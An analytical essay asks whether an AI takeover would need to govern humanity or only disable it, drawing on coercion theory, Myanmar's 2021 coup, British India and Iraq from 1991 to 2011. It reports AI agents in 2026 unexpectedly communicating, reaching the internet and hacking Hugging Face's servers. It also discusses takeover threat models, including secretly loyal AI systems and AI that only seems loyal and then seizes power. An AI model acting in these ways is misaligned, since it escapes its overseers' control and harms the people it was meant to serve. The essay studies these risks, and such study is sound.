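# Would an AI takeover need to govern humanity, or only disable it?

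## Three aims a takeover could have: governing, disabling and eliminating

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power, and people cannot take it back. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment could arise because developers train modern systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their goals line by line, and training can produce aims that nobody chose.

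In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual reasons to worry about an AI takeover. He defines power roughly as anything that helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, such as money, computing technology or energy generation. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal has a reason to seek it. Companies and armies are also giving AI systems more to do, and the systems may come to outnumber people. Bales calls this case far from decisive and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Experts disagree sharply. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

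Most of the argument about AI takeover is about whether AI systems would try to take power and whether they could. The common definitions leave open what they would have to do to people to succeed. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* counts it as defeat if AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. That list works well for Karnofsky's purpose, which was to rule out milder harms such as subtle manipulation, but its three outcomes require very different things of the AI systems. Enslaving people requires directing their work every day, containing them requires only keeping them where they are, and killing them requires no control afterward.

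Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, defines takeover more narrowly, as misaligned AIs "seizing effectively all power". The definition excludes power that AI systems get by paying or trading with people, as long as the AIs largely keep their bargains. It specifies who ends up with power, but not what happens to everyone else. Greenblatt makes separate, rough estimates of deaths, and he allows that killing people might help a takeover or might lose the AI human allies it still needed.

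### Why would a takeover be easier than a coup?

A coup is the seizure of a government by people inside the state, who then use its existing machinery. It depends on many people acting together. An American general who wanted to overthrow the government would have to give orders to officers who expected the attempt to fail and so would do better to report him than to obey. If he took the capital anyway, he would have to run the country without the legitimacy that elections confer.

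Critics of takeover stories question whether AI systems would escape these troubles. They point out that people who describe "the AI" launching a coup treat what might be a billion copies of a future model as a single agent with one purpose, and overlook the work of organising the copies, hiding the preparations and staying in control after the fighting. Intelligence does not remove those difficulties. Nor does it make force the obvious choice, since capable AI systems might gain wealth and legal rights peacefully and gradually come to direct existing institutions.

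The comparison with human plotters is weakest on organisation. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that shape its behaviour, so they may have much less to disagree about than a group of officers. An operator can also send the same change to millions of copies at once. Nobody has shown that copies with different tasks and different information would stay united. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate against humanity and asks only whether they could then win. He estimates that if a human-level system arrives around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The assumption of coordination matters a great deal, because that many skilled workers would be formidable with a single plan but might not be if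 they worked at cross purposes.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing unexpectedly found a way to communicate, reached the internet and spent days hacking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So agents can make contact with one another when nobody planned for it, but this is only a little evidence that they could sustain a worldwide plot, which is a far larger task than breaking into one company.

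Secrecy would matter less if people gave AI control willingly. *Takeover Not Required* (2025) predicts that they will. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop AI development before systems become too powerful to control. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply does what its AI recommends. If the AIs trade better than people, the second firm makes far more money than the cautious one.

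Taking control back would then require wide agreement to accept heavy losses. The essay illustrates how hard such agreement is to get with an example from US history. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. MIRI concedes that a tribute is a much weaker reason to switch things off than a threat to everyone's survival, but answers that people would first have to agree that the threat was real.

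A handover of this kind looks nothing like a coup, but it explains only how AI systems might come to run the economy and its infrastructure. They could then seize what people had entrusted to them, or build their own power supplies and supply chains. How they would treat people would still be an open question.

The comparison with coups may mislead most when it comes to keeping control afterwards. Officers who seize a state have to keep control of it because they want its tax revenue, its soldiers and officials who carry out instructions. An AI might want none of these. If it only wanted to be sure that nobody could switch it off or interfere with it, it could leave people to manage whatever remained of their affairs. If it wanted them gone, there would be nobody left to control. Some writers come close to this argument when they hold that good strategy and ordinary weapons would be enough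 to break governments and armies, and that individuals would offer little resistance after that. Yet they still call the event a coup, which suggests a new government, although the takeover they describe wouldn't need one.

This reply removes one of the burdens that critics list, but it does not show that an AI could disable or kill humanity. It also does not apply to an AI that still needs people to work for it.

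### Brute force and coercion

To *govern* a population is to make it obey continuing orders, such as to work, pay, report or stay put. Most coups and most occupations, in which an outside armed force controls a territory and its people, aim to do this. To *disable* a population or a state is to leave it unable to resist effectively, without directing its daily life. To *eliminate* a population is to kill all of it. For humanity that means extinction, which goes much further than the collapse of civilisation because the survivors of a collapse might rebuild.

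Governing differs from disabling and eliminating in the way that coercion differs from brute force. Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force gets a result whatever the opponent chooses, while coercion uses harm or the threat of it to get the opponent to choose compliance. Schelling developed his ideas when nuclear strategy dominated debate, but Biddle (2020) notes in *Coercion Theory* that they apply to every kind of force.

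Schelling illustrated the point with unarmed combat. A few blows can disable a man, but getting him to jail is harder because he has to walk there himself. A "come-along" hold makes him do so by threatening pain and giving relief as long as he keeps walking. He concluded that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration".

Brute force requires only enough strength to overpower the other side, but coercion requires more. The victim must understand what the coercer wants. He must expect harm if he refuses and believe he can avoid it by complying, because a man who is certain to die either way has no reason to cooperate. The two sides' interests cannot be completely opposed, or no bargain could leave the victim better off for giving in. Even when these conditions are met, the victim still decides whether to comply. According to an essay on coercion theory quoted on the blog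 Isegoria, even great powers with a lot of leverage meet resistance they did not expect.

A ruler can govern people only if they choose to obey, whether out of fear, for payment, or from habit or loyalty. Schelling lists occupying territory among the things a country can do forcibly, along with exterminating, disarming, disabling and confining. He also says that the threat of punitive violence kept the occupied countries quiet in the Second World War, and that Denmark came through almost unharmed because the threat worked. These remarks are compatible because troops can hold a street by strength alone, but the people who live there must still decide to open their shops and pay their taxes.

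Disabling and eliminating do not depend on those choices. An army that cannot move or communicate cannot fight, whatever its soldiers want. In practice, though, disabling can be hard to tell apart from governing, especially when people are confined. Schelling noticed that a jail can serve either purpose. A jail meant to keep criminals out of mischief succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten people into obeying the law succeeds if very few have to be locked up. The same distinction applies to Karnofsky's "forcibly contained" people. A barrier that nobody can cross disables the people behind it, but an order to stay indoors on pain of death governs them, if only lightly, because it relies on their obedience and somebody has to watch for those who disobey.

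The same attack can also affect different people in different ways. The early raids on London in 1940 threatened Londoners with pain. A few casualties were not going to coerce Churchill's government, but the raids still caused inefficiency by disrupting transport and making people late for work. An attack that fails to change a government's mind may still reduce what that government can do.

Elimination is brute force taken to its limit, and Schelling thought that it mainly required time and persistence. He judged that the United States could probably have killed Japan's whole population without nuclear weapons by August 1945, when the country was defenceless, but that Americans would not have persisted once victory had cooled the fury of war. In his view, nuclear weapons made such killing fast enough to carry out before anyone had time to reflect. An AI might not share the reluctance he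 expected of Americans, but it would still need time, and the people it was trying to kill might not be defenceless.

Bales instead distinguishes outcomes by what people would lose. Under *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; under *incapacitation*, people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and under *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Domination would be close to governing if the AI actively exercised its power. Incapacitation, which includes losing the power to get food and shelter, is more than disabling requires, since people who could not stop an AI might still farm and raise families. A successful takeover would cause disenfranchisement whichever aim the AI had. These categories are useful for judging how bad a takeover would be for its victims, but sorting by what the AI has to do is more useful for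 judging how hard a takeover would be to carry out.

### Four questions for any case

The practical differences between the aims come out when the same four questions are put to each historical case and each imagined takeover.

1. **How many forces does it take?** For governing, a common measure is the force ratio, the number of security personnel per thousand inhabitants. It ties the size of the job to the number of people, including those who would never fight. Disabling depends more on how much an opponent has to resist with, and on how easily an attacker can put it out of action. Eliminating again involves everybody, however remote or harmless.

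2. **For how long?** Orders to work or pay taxes need enforcing for as long as the ruler wants the work or the money. A disabling attack may be over quickly, but its effects last only until the other side recovers. Killing a population has an end point, which may be a long way off if some of the people hide or scatter.

3. **How much cooperation must the targeted people give?** A government needs clerks, drivers and informers, and many of them have to come from the population it rules. Disabling and eliminating need no help from their victims as such. The attacker may still need it for other reasons, for example if the same people run the power stations that keep its computers on.

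4. **What happens if the effort stops?** When a government stops enforcing its orders, people can ignore them, and a rival may start giving orders of its own. A disabled society can begin repairs. A dead population cannot come back, but its killer has to manage without it. Only a self-sufficient AI could do that, meaning AI systems and supporting industry that could maintain and copy themselves if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would last only until the machines it depended on broke down.

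## Myanmar since 2021: a coup that took the government but not the country

A coup needs fewer people than any other way of starting to govern a country. A few thousand soldiers, sometimes a few hundred, can replace the government of tens of millions overnight. In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak explains that plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to displace the government from control of the rest. They need a few military units to act and the others to stay in barracks. After that, they rely on officials to keep working. Tax inspectors and railway clerks usually go on taking orders from the same office when its holder changes.

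Luttwak did not think this would work everywhere. He looked for countries with a single political centre and no foreign power that could reverse the result, where few people outside a small elite took part in politics. Where more people took part, some of those given orders by the new rulers might refuse.

The plotters' immediate problem is the rest of the army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh assembled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He modelled a coup as a coordination game, in which each soldier's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. He argued against treating it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

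A soldier in the middle of a coup cannot easily tell who will win, and he may be killed for picking the losing side. If he cares only about ending up with the winners, he will join the plotters when he thinks their chances are better than even and stay loyal otherwise. If he dislikes the government, he may accept somewhat worse odds. Everyone around him is making the same guess, so a widespread belief that the coup has won can make it win. Plotters therefore hurry to a broadcasting station and announce that they are in charge, even though they may hold little more than the building. Singh found that success correlated strongly with the ability to project control in this way. Senior officers also succeeded more often than junior ones, since a general can spread the belief through ordinary orders.

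Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups, count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Meeting that standard doesn't show that the plotters can run a country.

### The strikes of 2021

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army arrested Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's elected leader, and President Win Myint, hours before a new parliament was due to sit for the first time. Suu Kyi's party had won the November 2020 election by a wide margin, and the generals alleged fraud. The army already held power within the state under a constitution it had drafted, which let it fill a quarter of the seats in parliament and choose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, ordered the coup himself, so soldiers had little reason to wonder which side their comrades would take. The coup succeeded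 by the seven-day test.

Within weeks of the coup, more than 400,000 civil servants went on indefinite strike, according to the most detailed account, the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar's *Effective Control in Myanmar* (2022). It reports that more than 100,000 teachers and up to 70 per cent of health workers walked out, and that the banks stopped operating. The council, founded by three former UN experts, wanted foreign governments to recognise the National Unity Government (NUG), a rival government appointed by elected lawmakers, so its judgements about who was winning call for some caution.

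Village and ward administrators, who collected revenue and handled local disputes, resigned across the country. The military government, or junta, appointed thousands of replacements, often former soldiers or members of the army's political party. Many of them resigned under pressure from their neighbours or died in attacks.

The public stopped cooperating too. State revenue fell by about a third in real terms, and 69 per cent of businesses reported paying no tax to the junta in the first three months of 2022. According to the council, unpaid electricity bills cost the junta more than a billion dollars in 2021. The council also cites reports of soldiers accompanying bill collectors. Soldiers can make households pay, but the junta then has to use troops to collect money that people used to pay unprompted.

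The generals had taken over ministries, courts, tax offices and schools, which worked only while their staff kept working. Soldiers turned some of the empty township offices into bases. The council concluded that the junta had become an occupying force rather than a government. Its test of control was whether the population generally obeyed, even if only out of fear, which is close to what this report means by governing.

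### How much of the country did the army hold?

After the army put down protests with lethal force, many young people left the cities and formed militias called People's Defence Forces. They allied with some of the ethnic armies that had fought the central government for decades. By September 2022 the council estimated that there were well over 150,000 resistance fighters. The army risked losing any area it did not actively defend, so sending troops to one front could mean giving up another.

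In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies began an offensive that drove the army out of much of the north. The following summer, one of the three captured Lashio, a city of 130,000 and a gateway to China (Radio Free Asia, *After 2024 setbacks, junta forces now control less than half of Myanmar*, 2024).

Estimates of how much territory the army still held depend heavily on who made them and what they counted. The Special Advisory Council sorted all 330 townships into eight categories, from stable junta control to full resistance control, and did so again in its *Effective Control in Myanmar 2024 Update* (2024), drawing on local contacts, experts and news reports. For the BBC's *Soldier-spies in Myanmar help pro-democracy rebels make crucial gains*, researchers asked several sources, at least one of them with no official tie to either side, about each of more than 14,000 village groups.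 They counted an area as under full army control only if the army-run administration or public services there were working normally.

In February 2023, the junta admitted that it lacked full control of over a third of townships, according to the newsletter International Intrigue in *Is the tide of Myanmar's war turning?* The NUG's acting president made a much larger claim that year, saying the resistance controlled most of the country's territory, according to Bloomberg's *Myanmar resistance leader claims majority control over territory in the country* (2023).

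For later years, *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026), by the research institute ISP-Myanmar, measured the territory resistance forces held, excluding contested land. SWP (2026), a German foreign-policy institute, gave a rough range for the junta's share.

| Date | Estimate by | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Special Advisory Council for Myanmar | Army has stable control of 17% of the land |
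| February 2023 | The junta, via International Intrigue | Army lacks full control of over a third of townships |
| September 2023 | The NUG, via Bloomberg | Resistance controls about 60% of the land |
| March 2024 | Special Advisory Council for Myanmar | Army has stable control of 14% of the land |
| November 2024 | BBC | Army fully controls 21% of the land, resistance and ethnic armies 42% |
| December 2025 | ISP-Myanmar | Resistance controls about 38% of the land |
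| February 2026 | SWP | Junta controls about 30–40% of the country |

The army lost a great deal of ground in 2024, so the apparent rise from 14 to 21 per cent that year was not a recovery. It probably reflects the different sizes of the areas being counted. The council classed a whole township as unstable if it was under regular attack, while the BBC's researchers could count the quiet village groups inside it as army-held. The council warned that most people in Myanmar lived under a mixture of authorities and that no map could show neat boundaries between them.

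Between 2022 and 2024, the land under stable army control shrank, but the share of the population living on it grew from 21 to 32 per cent because the army had concentrated on the large cities. In Yangon, the biggest, it used crackdowns and other authoritarian measures to raise the number of townships under its control from 11 to 30. The junta could impose obedience where it massed its forces, but it did not have enough forces to do so everywhere.

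### The army's recovery

The council's forecasts went badly wrong. In 2022 it saw no sign that the junta could regain the initiative, and thought the resistance might firmly control at least half the country within a year. It also judged that the junta lacked the officials even to hold an election. The junta held one in stages over the winter of 2025–26. UN experts called it neither free nor fair, but the new parliament made Min Aung Hlaing president in April 2026.

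By then the army was advancing. In *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war* (2026), the Associated Press attributed this to tens of thousands of new conscripts, supply problems and infighting among the army's opponents, and a change in China's policy. China had at first supported the ethnic armies' 2023 offensive, largely because the junta was letting criminal gangs flourish near the border. It later cut off arms supplies to the ethnic armies and pressed two of the three allies into ceasefires. The militias that had relied on those armies for expertise and ammunition soon retreated.

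The army has recaptured a larger share of the towns it lost than of the land. ISP-Myanmar's *Nine Percent of Lost Territories Recaptured by the MAF* (2026) lists 101 towns lost since the coup and 22 recaptured by June 2026, three of them through Chinese mediation. The army regained 24,124 square kilometres, or 8.86 per cent of the land it had lost, which implies total losses of about 272,000 square kilometres, roughly two-fifths of the country. BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta's Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* gives a lower count of 17 towns retaken by mid-May.

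An army can hold a town without governing the district around it. In *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support*, ACLED expected that the army could retake more towns with enough resources but would struggle to control the countryside, where resistance to military rule remained widespread. Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Struggles to Establish Control in Chin State* describes the same pattern in the west in 2026, though its source is a resistance body. In November the army claimed to have captured 11 resistance bases in the south, but in neighbouring Rakhine State, on the west coast, an all-out counteroffensive had made little headway after three months, according to Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026).

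The army took the government in a coup that lasted one morning. Almost six years later, it was stronger than it had been in 2024 but still did not govern the whole country. The war had killed more than 100,000 people by July 2026, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED in The Straits Times' *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on*.

### Does power rest on cooperation?

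In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, gave a general theory of why strikes like Myanmar's should work. He argued that rulers have no power of their own and depend on other people's labour, skills and money. Even their ability to punish depends on police and soldiers who follow orders. In his account, people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and if enough of them stop for long enough, the ruler can no longer govern. Sharp wrote a short handbook, *From Dictatorship to Democracy* (1993), for the Burmese opposition to an earlier junta.

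Hannah Arendt reached a similar view with a different argument in *On Violence* (1970). She defined power as people's ability to act together and violence as the use of tools to multiply one's strength. A gunman can get instant obedience, but nothing sustains it once he leaves. She held that violence can destroy power but never create it. She wrote that no government had ever relied on violence alone, because even a dictator who rules by torture needs secret police and informers.

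Myanmar fits Sharp's theory well up to a point. The strikes wrecked the civil administration within weeks, and bombing did not bring it back. But the army could still kill, and it found other people to cooperate with it. It conscripted young men and got weapons and diplomatic help from abroad, which a boycott by Burmese clerks could not stop. Sharp could fairly answer that conscripts and foreign suppliers are cooperating too, but that answer makes the theory much less useful for predicting whether a particular ruler will fall.

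British India is a harder test, because so few people ruled so many for so long. The 1931 census counted about 353 million inhabitants. The Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts, had roughly a thousand members, and one district officer might be responsible for a million people. The economic historian Angus Maddison put the British population in India at 168,000, with some 60,000 in the army and police and 4,000 in civil government. That is one British soldier or policeman for almost 6,000 inhabitants. Even including around 150,000 Indian soldiers and perhaps 200,000 Indian police, there were only a little over one soldier or policeman per thousand inhabitants, far below what planners of modern occupations ask for.

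The British managed this because Indians did most of the governing. Indian clerks kept the records, Indian constables made the arrests, and village headmen helped to collect the land revenue. Princes who accepted British supremacy ruled nearly a quarter of the population. In 1857, when much of the Bengal army mutinied, British authority collapsed across a large part of northern India. Britain regained control with troops from overseas and Indian soldiers who had stayed on its side, many of them from Punjab. The mutiny and its defeat both support Sharp's claim that the rulers needed Indian cooperation.

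Indians struggled to withdraw their cooperation from British rule. In 1920 Mohandas Gandhi asked them to leave government schools, courts and posts. Many students and lawyers did, but few officials resigned, and the army and police stayed loyal. Gandhi called off the campaign in 1922 after a crowd burned a police station and killed the policemen inside. In 1942 protesters in another mass campaign cut railways and telegraph lines, and the government used more than fifty battalions to crush most of it within a couple of months. Britain left five years later, exhausted by a world war and no longer sure of its Indian forces after sailors mutinied in 1946.

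The clerks who stayed at their desks were in much the same position as Singh's soldiers. A man who resigned alone would lose his salary and change nothing, and he could not know how many others would join him. Arendt similarly argued that slave masters were always outnumbered but better organised than the people they enslaved. She also thought that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre and submission against Hitler or Stalin. Rulers need cooperation, but their subjects can exploit this only if they can act together and endure the consequences. Myanmar's civil servants managed both within weeks, after a decade of partial democracy had given them an elected government to defend.

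### Could loyal AI systems do the work?

If a ruler's weakness is needing people, replacing them with machines would remove it. Arendt wrote that only robot soldiers could overturn the advantage that power has over violence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, develops the idea at length. It is mainly about how people such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company could seize a state using AI systems much more capable than those of 2025.

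The paper starts by observing that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems could take over those jobs and be loyal to one person. Their loyalty might be open, because a head of state insisted that military robots obey him, or secret, because someone at the AI company had trained them that way and it had passed unnoticed into later models. The new ruler could then keep the state running through a general strike and even do without the supporters who had helped him to power.

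Such forces would also change Singh's game. A commander whose robots were certain to obey would not need to persuade them that he was winning. He would still face any remaining human units, but Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. Spying would also be harder. The BBC found that many soldiers in Myanmar's army secretly passed information to the resistance, some because they had seen what the army did to civilians, and software that reliably obeyed the generals would not have done this.

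In Myanmar, though, the strikers also included nurses and teachers, so a loyal workforce would have needed far more than soldiers and clerks. Replacing the strikers would take robots that could do physical work cheaply and in great numbers. Forethought considers this possible and cites an estimate that the running cost of a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 an hour to under $1, but says that robots able to match people at every task would need significant technical progress.

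Even if AI replaced the state's employees, the state's subjects could still disobey. An AI tax office could send out perfect bills, and shopkeepers could still refuse to pay them. Cheap surveillance and tireless police would make refusal more dangerous, which might be enough to make them pay. A ruler whose machines produced everything he wanted might not need the shopkeepers' money, but he would then have less reason to govern them.

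The argument also applies to misaligned AI, except that the human ruler might be the first victim. Forethought notes that people might stage a successful coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and that those systems might then take power for themselves.

### Other states, and no state

Even a completely successful coup gives its leaders control of only one country, because officials in other countries never took orders from the captured government. China let an offensive against Myanmar's generals go ahead and later helped rescue them, and the generals controlled neither decision. An AI that took over one great power would face others with their own armies, and in several cases nuclear weapons.

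Forethought suggests that a coup in the country leading in AI might eventually give the coup's leaders control of the world, if rapid progress had put that country far ahead of everyone else. This is possible, but the later steps would be conquest or intimidation, and the ease of the original coup would be little evidence of how hard those steps would be. AI systems that already ran the armed forces of many countries might attempt several coups at once. They would have to succeed in every state that could strike back, and because each state would have different models and safeguards, success in one would not guarantee success in another.

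All of this would matter to an AI that wanted to govern. An AI that only wanted to make people unable to stop it would not need tax offices or village administrators, except where people in those jobs kept its machines running. A strike severe enough to ruin the junta would help such an AI.

Myanmar offers a small example of disabling without governing. The Special Advisory Council found that in about a third of townships in 2022, small and inexperienced resistance units had made it impossible for the junta to exercise effective control but had not been able to take control themselves. The units had limited training and few modern weapons, but their neighbours helped by refusing to pay or obey the junta. They disabled local administration, but the army could still bomb the same townships from the air. An AI that wanted to be safe from humans would have to deal with armies like this in every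 country that had one.

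## Iraq from 1991 to 2011: a country first disabled, then occupied

The United States tried first to disable Iraq and then to govern it, which makes the two aims easier to compare than they would be across different countries. In 1991 an American-led coalition wrecked much of Iraq's electricity system while driving its army out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded the previous August. For the next twelve years the United States and its allies kept Iraq too weak to attack its neighbours but left its dictator, Saddam Hussein, in charge. In 2003 they invaded, removed him and took on governing about 25 million people.

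### The war of 1991

The coalition had five months to assemble its forces, mostly in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq made no serious attempt to stop it. By February 1991 about 540,000 Americans and more than 200,000 allied troops had arrived. The air campaign lasted 43 days. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a study by Congress's auditors, the United States had about 1,600 combat aircraft in the region by the end of the war. American aircraft flew about 40,000 sorties against ground targets and another 50,000 in support. The United States dropped 85 per cent as much bomb tonnage per day as it had on Germany and Japan in the Second World War. By Human Rights Watch's count, precision weapons made up 7,400 of the 84,200 tons of ordnance, less than a tenth.

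The ground attack that followed lasted 100 hours. American commanders estimated that Iraq had lost some 3,800 tanks to air and ground attack, while the United States lost 15. About 150 Americans died in combat. The war cost about $61 billion, and allies such as Saudi Arabia and Japan paid most of it.

Iraq's electricity shortage lasted much longer than the bombing. Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016), a blog post that draws on surveys from the time, cites a Harvard estimate that the war damaged 17 of the country's 20 generating plants, 11 of them beyond repair. Four months after the fighting, Iraq was generating only 20 to 25 per cent of its pre-war power. Without power, water purification and sewage treatment stopped, and disease spread. A UN team that visited in March called conditions "near apocalyptic". Human Rights Watch reported estimates of the total damage of $60 billion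 from an exiled banker and $200 billion from Iraq's deputy prime minister, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The demographer Beth Daponte later estimated that the war killed about 56,000 Iraqi soldiers and 3,500 civilians directly, and a further 111,000 through its effects on health. The last figure is the least certain because it depends on how many people would have died anyway. If it is even roughly right, the loss of clean water and medical care killed many times more civilians than the bombs did.

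The coalition also overestimated what its bombing had achieved. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that the Pentagon and weapons manufacturers had overstated how well the most advanced weapons performed, and that several major targets had suffered less damage than the Pentagon told Congress. Soon after the war, UN inspectors discovered a nuclear weapons programme much larger than the coalition's planners had known about, and pilots had missed much of it because they were never given those targets.

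### Twelve years of containment

The ceasefire left Saddam with enough of an army to fight his own people. According to Charles Duelfer, who wrote the American government's main account of Iraq's weapons programmes (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004), rebellions broke out in all but two provinces. Saddam's forces crushed them with tanks, with helicopters that the ceasefire allowed them to fly and, Duelfer says, with chemical weapons. Daponte put the deaths at about 35,000. The army that had collapsed in front of the coalition could still overwhelm lightly armed rebels, so calling an army disabled makes little sense without saying whom it can no longer fight.

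In the north, more than a million Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran. Coalition troops went in to protect them, and Kurdish parties governed much of the area from then on. American, British and, for some years, French aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, and Iraqi military aircraft that entered these zones risked attack.

The patrols were cheap by the standards of war. The United States spent roughly a billion dollars a year on them and kept around 20,000 military personnel in the region. The patrols flew well over 200,000 sorties, and Iraqi gunners never shot down a crewed aircraft. Duelfer nonetheless thought the exchange favored Saddam, because firing at the patrols cost him almost nothing and he could keep doing it indefinitely.

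Containment kept Iraq from invading another country after 1991. It worked partly by brute force, through destroyed tanks and blocked imports, and partly by coercion in Schelling's sense, by convincing Saddam that an attack would fail. In October 1994 he moved elite troops towards Kuwait, then pulled them back after the United States rushed forces to the area. His army could still have done Kuwait a good deal of harm, but the prospect of another defeat deterred him.

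UN sanctions limited what Saddam Hussein could rebuild. They banned arms sales and, until the Oil-for-Food programme began in 1996, nearly all oil exports. They also ruined the currency and much of the middle class. In 1999 a UNICEF survey, conducted with the Iraqi government, suggested that child mortality had more than doubled, which implied some 500,000 extra child deaths. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and the researchers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the government had manipulated the earlier data. The 500,000 figure, the most famous estimate of the sanctions' harm, is therefore probably false, though the sanctions did do serious harm.

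The sanctions also depended on other countries to enforce them, and fewer did so over time. Saddam sold oil below the market price to people he thought could help him, and some members of the UN Security Council violated the council's own resolutions. Duelfer estimated that Iraq's revenue from the oil programme rose from $250 million in 1996 to $2.76 billion in 2001. Smugglers brought in 380 rocket engines, and Syria reopened a pipeline for Iraqi oil over American objections. By 2001 Saddam could reasonably expect the restrictions to collapse.

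### How could anyone tell that Iraq had disarmed?

Under the ceasefire terms, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Duelfer concluded that Saddam at first tried to hide weapons from the inspectors, then decided in the summer of 1991 to get rid of his stocks so that the UN would lift sanctions. Iraq destroyed many of them in secret and kept poor records. It also held on to some production equipment that it could pass off as civilian, and denied ever having had a biological programme. Duelfer told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war (*Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Arms Control Today).

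In 2002 almost nobody outside Iraq knew this. Inspectors were asking Iraq to prove that it no longer had the weapons, but it had destroyed much of the proof along with them. The Iraqis had also learned how outsiders searched. An Iraqi minister once asked why Americans always attacked buildings. Analysts used overhead images to work out what a building was for and assumed that destroying it would destroy the capability, so the Iraqis moved the important equipment out. After inspectors began investigating the agencies closest to Saddam, he had good reason to use other agencies.

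A search that finds nothing can leave a suspicious observer almost as suspicious as before. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a country has weapons, and an 80 per cent chance that inspectors would miss them if it did. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the country has weapons falls to 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3), or about 65 per cent. More searches will help only if the inspectors use different methods, because weapons hidden well enough to escape one team may well escape the next.

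Iraq had earned much of this suspicion. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and the government had to admit much of what it had concealed. Kamil also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but American analysts gave more weight to the proof that Iraq had lied. They had underestimated its nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake.

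A 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, blamed analysts for not looking at events from the point of view of a paranoid dictatorship. *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), a conservative commentary in PJ Media, quotes the review's admission that by late 1995 Iraq's statements were mostly true. The analysts had not spent enough time considering that possibility.

Saddam feared Iran, and he told his American interrogator that he had deliberately been ambiguous about his weapons to deter it. Convincing the United States that Iraq was harmless would have meant convincing Iran too. A government that has lost its best weapons may be afraid to prove it to one enemy because others would also find out.

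Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors who returned in late 2002, reported in February 2003 that he had no evidence of banned weapons. The invasion began the following month. It took the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than 1,200 British and American experts who could go anywhere in the occupied country, to confirm his assessment, according to Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004). David Kay, who first led the search, said that everyone who entered Iraq had expected to find weapons more easily, according to Brookings (2016).

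Doubt about the weapons was one of several causes of the war. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years, and Duelfer thought Saddam might have stayed in power if al-Qaeda had not attacked the United States in September 2001. The doubt made the case for invasion much easier to argue, and the threat of force could not resolve that doubt. Washington had surrounded Iraq with an army that, in Duelfer's view, it could not have kept there for long. It had to either use the army or bring it home without knowing whether Iraq had the weapons.

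### The occupation

Iraq's army had never replaced most of what it lost in 1991, and Baghdad fell within three weeks of the invasion. *The Wages of War* (Conetta, 2003) estimated that major combat killed 11,000 to 15,000 Iraqis and about 201 coalition troops. The United States had a similar experience in Afghanistan, where 300 American special forces, with air power and local allies, brought down the Taliban in 2001. Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003) pointed out that eighteen months later, 50 times as many American and allied soldiers, 15,000 in all, were trying to secure the country.

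Looters gutted most of Baghdad's ministries while American soldiers looked on without orders to stop them. In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American administrator, barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs and then dissolved the army. Bremer argued that there was no army left to dissolve because the conscripts had gone home and their barracks were in ruins. But some American officers had been planning to call units back, and by issuing the order Bremer told several hundred thousand men with military training that they had no future in the new state. Unlike Luttwak's plotters, who keep the old state's soldiers and officials at work, the occupiers had to build much of a new state while fighting people they had dismissed from the old one.

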